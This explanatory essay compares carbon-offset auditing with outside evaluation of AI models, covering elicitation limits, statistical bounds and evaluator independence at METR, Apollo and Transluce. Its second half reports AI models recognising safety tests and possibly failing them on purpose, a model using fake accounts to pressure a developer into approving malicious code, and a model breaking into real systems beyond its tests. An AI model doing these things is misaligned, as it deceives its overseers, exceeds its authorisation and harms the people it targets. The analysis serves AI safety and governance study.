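Verra's auditor scores should discourage careless reports, but they measure whether an auditor satisfies Verra's reviewers. An auditor that approves 910 credits under a methodology that allows 1,000 could score perfectly. Verra publishes the results partly to help developers choose an auditor, and they will look for a high approval rate. A high rate might mean the auditor catches mistakes early, or only that it knows what Verra accepts. The first public results cover reviews that closed in 2025, which is too short a record to show whether auditing has improved.

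Suspension is a stronger threat. According to Ostfeld, Verra had never suspended an auditor before it suspended four firms over the Chinese rice projects. It had first asked the firms to explain why they missed the problems and to prevent a recurrence, and judged their response inadequate. Verra later reopened its reviews of some other projects the firms had audited, provided that the lead auditor had not worked on the rejected rice projects. This spared developers who had done nothing wrong, but it also shows how hard it is to punish an auditor without punishing its clients. The UN had used the same sanction years before. Murray's *Carbon market under fire as UN suspends British CDM project accreditor* reported the CDM's second suspension of an auditor within a year.

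The Paris Agreement Crediting Mechanism, which succeeds the CDM, requires auditors to analyse threats to their own impartiality. Drilled reports that these threats include developing, financing or advising on carbon projects. The rules still let developers choose and pay their auditors. The mechanism's Supervisory Body told Drilled that it assesses auditors rigorously before accrediting them and monitors them afterwards. Giles replied that no analysis or procedure would change the conflict of interest that comes from being paid by the developer. Self-assessment looks especially weak given the lawsuit experiments, in which people expected to find bias in their opponents but not in themselves.

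Isometric goes furthest because it selects and pays the auditor itself and charges the buyers of credits. Lukas May, its chief commercial officer, told Drilled that buyers want their money to have a real effect on the climate. Some do, but a buyer who mainly wants to advertise a carbon-neutral product also gains from cheap, plentiful credits. Giles values Isometric's approach more as an admission from inside the industry that the conflict is real than as a solution. ERS, whose secretariat also appoints auditors, evaluates their competence and how well they assess projects. It isn't yet known whether these arrangements make either registry's credits more accurate. Comparing Isometric directly with Verra would be misleading because Isometric's buyers want carbon removal, which often has a clearer baseline than forest protection.

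Most of the market has not followed them. Four years after Lund proposed pairing independent payment with better rules, Carbon Market Watch (2014) was still asking for a UN body to assign and pay the CDM's auditors. A working group convened by ICVCM discussed having registries pay auditors, but its July 2026 report did not recommend it. The group included auditors, their trade body, developers and Verra, who all have a stake in the present arrangement. It argued that changing who pays does not by itself remove conflicts of interest, which is true but a weak reason to leave this one in place.

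The group recommended several smaller changes:

- Developers would pay much of the fee before they know the result.
- Registries would limit how many audits in a row a firm or individual can do for the same client.
- An audit firm could not also advise the client, even through an affiliate.
- A developer could not switch auditors while the first one's objections remained unresolved.

The last change would stop a developer from shopping around mid-audit. Early payment protects an auditor's current fee but not its next contract. Gujarat had a three-year rotation limit on paper, and auditors still filed false readings. ICVCM has not adopted the group's proposals as requirements. It would also have difficulty checking whether they worked in the field, because its *Annual Assurance Summary Report* (2026) relied on a desk review of registries' submissions and public information.

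### Making the baseline easier to check

Standardised baselines leave developers and auditors less discretion. VM0048 does this for forest protection, but it had produced no credits by the spring of 2026. For tree planting, carbonfyi's *Carbon Market News* (2026) reports that in May Verra approved three companies to supply the remote-sensing data behind its performance benchmarks. If the companies' figures differ and developers can choose among them, developers will regain some flexibility in setting baselines.

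The Paris mechanism's standard for setting baselines dates only from May 2025, according to UNFCCC's *Rules and Regulations*. In one early sign of its effect, SDG News, citing the Supervisory Body, reports that a project moving over from the CDM received about 40% fewer credits than under the old rules. That is a substantial cut, but nobody can tell from the percentage whether the remaining credits are real. In the example above, it would reduce a claim of 1,000 credits to 600, which is still three times the true figure.

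Discounts leave the baseline uncertain and reduce the number of credits issued to compensate. The simplest is a flat percentage. The Paris mechanism automatically cancels at least 2% of credits, according to Carbon Market Institute's *COP28 Article 6.4 breakdown* (2024). In the hypothetical forest, this would remove 4,800 of the 240,000 credits, 180,000 of which were unearned. A much bigger flat discount would drive out projects that need the money, as van Benthem and Kerr's model showed.

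An uncertainty discount depends on how good the evidence is:

credits = estimated saving − margin of error

In the synthetic control example, researchers estimated that the project had saved 60,000 tonnes, give or take 45,000. After subtracting the margin of error, the registry would issue 15,000 credits. If better data halved that margin, the project would receive 37,500, so the developer would gain from making its claim easier to check. The old forest methodologies created the opposite incentive. Under this discount, a good project might earn nothing if deforestation in its region fluctuates widely. The discount also relies on an honest margin of error, and the statistical margin leaves out adverse selection.

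Another approach is to credit only projects where it is clear what would have happened without the credits, such as methane capture at an unregulated landfill. The CDM's founding rules, which governments adopted alongside UNFCCC's *Decision 15/CP.7* (2001), partly followed this approach. They limited forestry projects to tree planting, which excluded payments for preventing deforestation. But they also admitted wind farms and dams that would often have been built anyway.

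Even when it is clear what would have happened without a project, it can become less clear once credits are valuable. HFC-23 destruction had the best record in the synthesis by Probst and colleagues. But EIA UK (2026), the British arm of the campaign group Environmental Investigation Agency, reports that chemical firms in China and India produced extra HFC-23 to earn credits for destroying it. An auditor could have measured every tonne destroyed and still approved too many credits. A registry can limit this by capping credits at the plant's past output of the gas.

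### Making auditors pay for excess credits

Liability would give an auditor a reason to fear approving too many credits. The CDM's founding rules already provided for it. If the Executive Board suspended an auditor or withdrew its accreditation, and found serious faults in one of its reports, the Board could appoint another auditor to review the project. If the review showed that the project had received too many credits, the first auditor had 30 days to buy and cancel tonnes equal to the excess. It also had to pay for the review.

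The Board had to suspend the auditor before it could use this procedure. IISD, a think tank that reports on UN negotiations, noted that the Board wanted governments to reconsider this condition. The Board also needed to decide what counted as the auditor's fault. UNFCCC's *Procedures to address significant deficiencies* (2011) proposed that an auditor should be liable if it had misapplied a "clear and known" requirement, but that nobody would be liable if the requirement was unclear. If the developer had done something the auditor could not reasonably have detected, the Board could reduce the project's future credits instead.

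UNFCCC's *Recommendation of the Executive Board of the clean development mechanism* (2012) narrowed the proposed liability of auditors further. An auditor would have to replace excess credits only if it had broken a rule in force at the time, through professional negligence or fraud. Anyone challenging a report would have to do so within three years, and an outside critic would have to deposit $10,000, refundable if the Board opened a review. In 2014, Carbon Market Watch was still calling for liability rules.

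The wording is narrow because making an auditor replace excess credits requires someone to establish how many credits the project should have received. In the hypothetical forest, an auditor who approved the inflated carbon stock would owe 48,000 credits, because a second team could prove the error by measuring the trees. But if the methodology allowed the developer's deforestation forecast, the auditor would have broken no rule by accepting it and would owe nothing for the 180,000 credits that came from the inflated baseline.

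The Board's draft also judged negligence partly by the care that auditors in good standing ordinarily take. This is a normal legal standard, but it works badly against a bias that the whole profession shares, because under it an auditor who accepts generous baselines isn't negligent if most other auditors accept them too.

Liability is also expensive for auditors. At $10 each, the 48,000 credits would cost $480,000, which could be many times the audit fee. ICVCM's working group warned that liability may be out of proportion to fees, particularly on large projects. Auditors might check more carefully, but with so few of them, some might refuse large projects instead. The group still favoured making auditors share responsibility for their own serious errors.

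Tighter methodologies would make auditor liability more useful, because an auditor who departs from a fixed calculation has made a provable error. Registries can also seek compensation from the developer. Ostfeld reports that Verra did this in September 2025 for 15 million excess credits from the Kariba project, but made no change to credits that buyers had already used.

### Giving up the offset claim

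A company can also buy credits as a contribution to climate action, without claiming that they offset its own emissions. Suppose it emits 10,000 tonnes and buys 10,000 credits, of which a quarter represent real savings. A claim to be carbon neutral would be wrong by 7,500 tonnes, but the company could truthfully say that it helped to protect a forest, even though nobody knows the exact saving. EIA UK, which opposes offsetting, accepts that precision matters less for contributions, because it could be enough to know that a project helps.

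A contribution doesn't make a non-additional project additional, though. Money given to a wind farm that would have been built anyway is wasted, whatever the donor claims. EIA UK adds that contributions don't solve perverse incentives or human rights problems either.

The main objection to giving up offset claims is that companies would pay much less for credits. A firm that buys credits so it can advertise carbon-neutral flights may lose interest if it can claim only to have helped. EIA UK acknowledges that buyers use a very small share of voluntary credits to claim only that they helped, and that most developers still earn most of their profits from offsetting. Verra says carbon finance is the only climate finance that reaches many of the communities its projects serve. If so, giving up offset claims could close projects that do some good.

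But keeping the claims has not protected that finance, since many buyers left the market after the scandals. Offset claims also carry a legal risk. In 2025 EnergyAustralia settled a greenwashing case and apologised to more than 400,000 customers for marketing that may have led them to believe their energy use was carbon neutral.

A smaller contribution market could be better or worse for the climate, depending on what buyers would do without offsets. Suppose companies buy 100 offset credits, of which 25 are real, and a share s of the 100 replaces cuts the companies would otherwise have made. The net saving is 25 − 100s tonnes. If contributions raised a tenth as much money for the same projects, they would save 2.5 tonnes and replace no cuts. Offsets would save more only if s is below 22.5%.

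Nobody has a reliable figure for s in the voluntary market. In a 2025 study cited by EIA UK, the Öko-Institut, a German research institute, could not establish whether using credits causes companies to cut their own emissions more or less. In a compliance programme such as California's, each credit allows an extra tonne of pollution, so s is close to 100%. 100 credits of the same quality would then add about 75 tonnes to emissions.

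## Can anyone certify that an AI system lacks a dangerous capability?

Companies that build advanced AI systems also ask outsiders to vouch for something nobody can observe directly, namely that a system lacks a dangerous capability. Before releasing a new model (the trained program behind a product such as ChatGPT or Claude), a developer usually tests whether it could do serious harm, for instance by helping someone make a biological weapon or by breaking into computer networks unaided. If the model can't do such things, it matters much less who uses it or whether it always behaves as intended. So developers want to be able to say that a capability is absent, and governments and the public want independent confirmation.

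One clear success in a test is enough to show that a model has a capability. To find out what a model can do, testers have to draw out its best performance by rewording instructions, supplying tools and allowing enough time, which is called elicitation. When the model fails, the testers learn only that their elicitation didn't find the capability, and a better attempt might have.

### What 300 failures prove

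Suppose testers ask a model 300 times to break into a practice network, and it fails every time. If its true success rate is p and the attempts are independent, the probability of 300 failures in a row is:

(1 − p)³⁰⁰

When p is 1%, this comes to about 5%. The testers can therefore say with 95% confidence that the success rate is below about 1%. As a rule of thumb, the bound is three divided by the number of trials, so it would be about 10% after 30 failures and 0.1% after 3,000.

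A success rate below 1% can still be dangerous. A model that succeeds on average once in every 200 attempts has a 22% chance of failing all 300 test attempts and looking harmless. A criminal who could let it try 1,000 times would almost certainly get in at least once, though a defender might notice the failed attempts first.

The trials may also be less independent than they look. Suppose the 300 attempts were 30 tries at each of ten practice networks, and the model nearly always gets the same result on a given network. The attempts then provide little more evidence than ten independent trials would, and the bound is about 26% rather than 1%.

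Even 300 independent failures are evidence only about the prompts, tools and effort that the testers used. Perhaps the model failed because it couldn't keep notes, and would succeed 40% of the time if it could. Another 2,700 failed attempts without notes would lower the upper bound on its success rate without notes to 0.1%, but its success rate with notes would still be 40%. Similarly, remeasuring a forest's trees doesn't correct its baseline.

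How much a failed test should reassure anyone depends on whether the test would have found the capability. Let c be the probability, before the test, that the model has the capability, and d the chance that the test would reveal it if so. If a model without the capability always fails, then after a failure the probability that the model has it is:

c(1 − d) / [c(1 − d) + (1 − c)]

Suppose the probability that an AI system has a dangerous capability is 20% before testing, and a test then finds no sign of it. If the test had a 90% chance of detecting the capability when present, the probability falls to about 2%. With a 50% chance of detection it falls only to 11%, and with no chance it stays at 20%. The tester's honesty doesn't change this, just as an honest carbon auditor improves the mix of approved projects only as far as the test can distinguish good projects from bad ones. Testers mostly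 have to guess the chance of detection, although they can count how many trials they ran.

### Why testers miss capabilities

Limited testing effort is the simplest reason certification is difficult. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, tested Claude Opus 5.5 before its developer, Anthropic, released it, with five tasks and ten business days of access through Anthropic's programming interface. METR called the evaluation preliminary and said it was not meant to verify compliance with any threshold in Anthropic's policies. In 2025 METR had relatively little time to test OpenAI's o3, according to TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test*. METR expected that more effort to elicit the model's capabilities would produce higher scores.

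Someone who later builds better scaffolding may also get a model to do things its original testers could not get it to do. Scaffolding is software that lets a model search, run code and work through a task in steps. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, treated scaffolding as a key factor in improving performance in its first trends report, according to the trade association techUK's *UK AI Security Institute releases inaugural Frontier AI Trends Report*.

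Fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on selected examples, can have the same effect. A developer that keeps a model on its own servers can restrict fine-tuning and withdraw the model if someone discovers a problem, but it loses both options once it publishes the model's weights, the numbers that make it work. A claim that such a published model lacks a capability has to cover every later improvement anyone might make.

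As models improve, tests become weaker evidence that a capability is absent. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blog's commentary on the company's report, notes that Anthropic's best task-based tests for automated AI research have saturated, meaning that models now do so well on them that the scores no longer show a limit. Anthropic still rated the risk as low, but with less confidence than before. A developer in this position can write harder tests or rely on other evidence, such as how much its own research has sped up, but that other evidence requires more judgement to interpret.

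Models also increasingly recognise tests. AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026) reports OpenAI's statement that its newer models can often tell when someone is testing them. A model that notices may give the answers its evaluators expect instead of acting as it would in daily use. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reports that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether a model behaves as its developer intends.

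The 96% figure is easy to overinterpret because it comes from tests of behaviour, not capability. A model can consider that it may be in a test and still perform at its best. A model that also suspected a test in ordinary use might behave the same in both settings. The figure matters for claims that a model lacks a capability if suspicion lowers performance in tests but not elsewhere.

If it did, the bound would be much weaker. If a model recognised 96% of capability tests and deliberately failed all of those, only about 12 of the 300 trials would carry any information, and the bound on its real success rate would be about 22%. If it recognised every test, no number of trials would help. Deliberately failing every recognised test is an extreme case, and AISI's figure isn't evidence that any model does this. But Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026), which argues that the company's models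 are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, lists among its limitations that these capabilities might be stronger than the company believes and that awareness of evaluation might be more common.

Specialists with access to the same models can disagree about what good test results mean. In an AISI test, Claude Mythos 5 used fake accounts to pressure a real software developer into approving malicious code. Newer models behaved better. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether the improvement came from better training or from awareness of being evaluated. Both explanations predict the same test results, so repeating the tests wouldn't show which is right unless the testers could make them much harder to recognise as tests.

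### METR's review of Anthropic

In October 2026, METR assessed Anthropic's conclusion that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was low (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). Misalignment means that a model pursues aims its developer didn't intend. METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. It gave much less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. The reviewers called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

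METR's agreement therefore rests largely on an absence claim, that the model can't evade its developer's controls. Such a model can't do much harm whatever its goals, so METR's conclusion is only as strong as the evidence for that claim. The conclusion also won't hold for long, because each new model is likely to be more capable than the last. And if Anthropic's methods would have produced a reassuring report whether or not the risk was high, the report adds little to what METR already believed. In the formula's terms, METR doubted that d was large.

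Anthropic had the right to veto publication of METR's review and to redact any part of it, but it let the critical review appear without redactions. METR changed only some wording and details in response to Anthropic's comments. This counts against the idea that evaluators who depend on a developer's cooperation will always tell it what it wants to hear, although readers would never see a review that a company had vetoed.

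The reviewers also had limited evidence, because they based their review, which they called relatively lightweight, only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

METR later had much deeper access for a separate question, whether AI was automating AI research at Anthropic. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July had been low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. The two judgements are compatible because an early warning threshold is supposed to come well before the danger. A claim that a dangerous capability is absent therefore needs a precise definition, since an evaluator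 can confirm that a model isn't catastrophic while doubting that it falls below a lower threshold.

### Who pays and who can redact

METR doesn't have the carbon auditor's most obvious conflict of interest, because it doesn't lose a fee if its findings are critical. It accepts no payment for its risk assessments, according to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, though AI companies provide access and tokens (the units in which they meter use of a model). METR said in August 2026 that it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months.

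METR could lose its access, which Anthropic gives voluntarily. SE Gyges, who writes a newsletter on AI, argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026) that METR is not meaningfully independent and that Anthropic could revoke any authority METR has over it. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges thinks the independence rules for accountants would probably disqualify METR from auditing Anthropic.

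The experiments on financial auditors give this objection some support, because advisers paid a flat fee still favoured the side they advised. But METR publishes conclusions that its hosts can't have wanted. Besides the October review, METR (2026) reported in May that Anthropic's February risk report didn't adequately support its conclusion about automated research. Few carbon auditors have publicly criticised a client in this way.

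In October 2026 Anthropic gave METR more access and independence. The Japanese editor 春夏冬 (2026) reports in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* that six METR staff received company hardware, office space and nearly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk team. Anthropic also gave up any veto over METR's risk analyses, but it can still redact material. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR's evaluators said they could share their main conclusions freely but that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence they found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other AI developers move faster.

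OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which named four outside organisations whose staff would work inside the company: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. In September its chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised outside evaluators "employee-like access". Critics told NPR that the programme fell far short of this (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

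The published terms differ between assessors. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out one agreement, and Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes another. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) quotes parts of the Apollo agreement.

| Assessor | Access | Limits on publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six staff, with tools close to those of Anthropic's own risk team | Anthropic has no veto but can redact non-public information |
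| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six staff for four months, within agreed limits | OpenAI can ask for redactions of confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks with a handful of models and selected tests | OpenAI can ask for redactions, and Transluce can't publish results on models that OpenAI uses only internally |

Transluce takes no payment, though OpenAI covers its computing costs and approves the staff who take part. The safety committee of OpenAI's board will receive the unredacted findings. The ban on publishing results about internal models is the most serious obstacle to claiming that a dangerous capability is absent, because a company's most capable model may be unreleased. Apollo can't publish what employees say unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. Transluce and Apollo can both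 tell readers how the restrictions affected their conclusions.

Goodfire is closer to a contractor. Its main audience is OpenAI's researchers. Mowshowitz cites a news report that OpenAI considered buying the company for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined.

OpenAI also helps set the rules for assessing it. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company published four areas and seven principles for outside assessors in September, including time to fix problems before findings are published. A delay is reasonable when a finding would show others how to exploit a weakness. But a company that chooses the areas can leave out the question it least wants answered. C-Quest was in a similar position when it helped write the methodology for its own cookstoves.

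Redaction may matter more than payment in AI evaluation. Outside researchers discovered most of the over-crediting in carbon markets by comparing published project documents with satellite images, which didn't require the auditors' cooperation. Ajeya Cotra, who worked on a METR investigation of OpenAI, makes a related argument in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026). If evaluators publish their evidence and methods, other scientists can judge whether they did a good job, and companies find it harder to get away with hiring overly friendly evaluators. When a company redacts most of the important evidence, readers have to trust the evaluator's judgement, even if the evaluator is honest about what is missing.

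### Can a later test settle it?

Several people in this debate compare AI evaluators with other inspectors. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, likened embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom banking regulators place inside banks. Gyges rejects that comparison because a bank can't dismiss its regulator, and compares METR with financial auditors instead. The comparison with carbon offsets addresses the difficulty of proving that something is absent, which the other two do not. It is an inference from the evidence on both subjects, not a finding by Amodei or Gyges.

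Like a carbon offset baseline, a claim that a model lacks a capability is about what would happen under conditions that nobody has tried. For a model, these might be better tools or a more determined user. A second team can test the model under those conditions later if the developer keeps a copy, whereas no one can rerun the same ten years in a forest without the carbon project.

Later discoveries can therefore be used to check an AI evaluator's work. If METR found no sign of a capability in January and another team demonstrated it in the same model in June, the demonstration would show that METR's tests had missed something. Over many models, a regulator could compare evaluators by how often later tests overturned their conclusions. A carbon registry can't compare its auditors' baselines this way, because it can only check them against other estimates.

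Anthropic has had to correct a related claim of absence. The company searched about 141,000 records of cybersecurity tests for cases in which Claude had broken into real systems outside the test, and in July 2026 it reported three. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the search had missed a set of records. Staff noticed them in August while assembling material for METR, and found a fourth incident. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million records, had Claude review 9.2 million of them more closely, and found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

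The second search is much better evidence than the first, and it was possible only because the records survived, but it still isn't proof. A search that catches only half of all incidents would find all four known ones about 6% of the time, and the known incidents may have been the easiest to spot. Claude also reviewed records of its own conduct, so a blind spot in the model could affect both the incident and the search for it.

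Backchecks of this kind have three weaknesses. They can refute a claim that a capability is absent but can't confirm it, because a later failure only shows that one more method didn't work. They can also come too late, because a dangerous capability may be discovered only when someone uses it. And a second team that repeats the first team's tests will probably repeat its mistakes, as a second carbon auditor would when checking a baseline.

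The last weakness is worse for AI because a model may respond to being tested. A forest grows or burns the same way whether or not anyone is measuring it, so only people react to an offset audit. An AI evaluator has to allow for the reactions of both the developer and the model. Cotra points out that it's hard to tell whether a company's training has improved a model's alignment or only taught it to do well on the tests. If the model has learned to recognise tests in general, even a retest by a wholly independent team could fail for the same reason as the original.

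Deeper access is the main proposal for dealing with this. OpenAI has let outside groups test early versions of its models since GPT-4, according to its *Strengthening safety with external testing*. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing a nearly finished model shortly before release is not enough, partly because models may recognise the tests and partly because serious risks can arise earlier, inside the company. Apollo has an interest in this conclusion because it wants to be an embedded evaluator, but the reasoning is sound. An evaluator who can read training records, test intermediate versions and look at how employees use the model doesn't have to judge it only by its results in pre-release tests.

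More access makes evaluators more likely to find a capability that exists, but they could still miss it, because nobody can try every tool and every form of training. They can certify only that a team with specified access, tools, skills and time tried to get a particular model to do a particular thing and didn't succeed. That statement would at least be precise enough to check, whereas Cotra thinks most of the safety claims AI companies make today are too imprecise for anyone to verify or disprove. But people may read it as a guarantee, as buyers of carbon credits did with audits.

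A narrow certificate also lets others judge the evaluator fairly. If a second team soon elicits the capability with the same access and tools, the first team probably did poor work. If eliciting it takes better scaffolding that nobody had in January, the first team's work may have been sound, but the model needs a new assessment.
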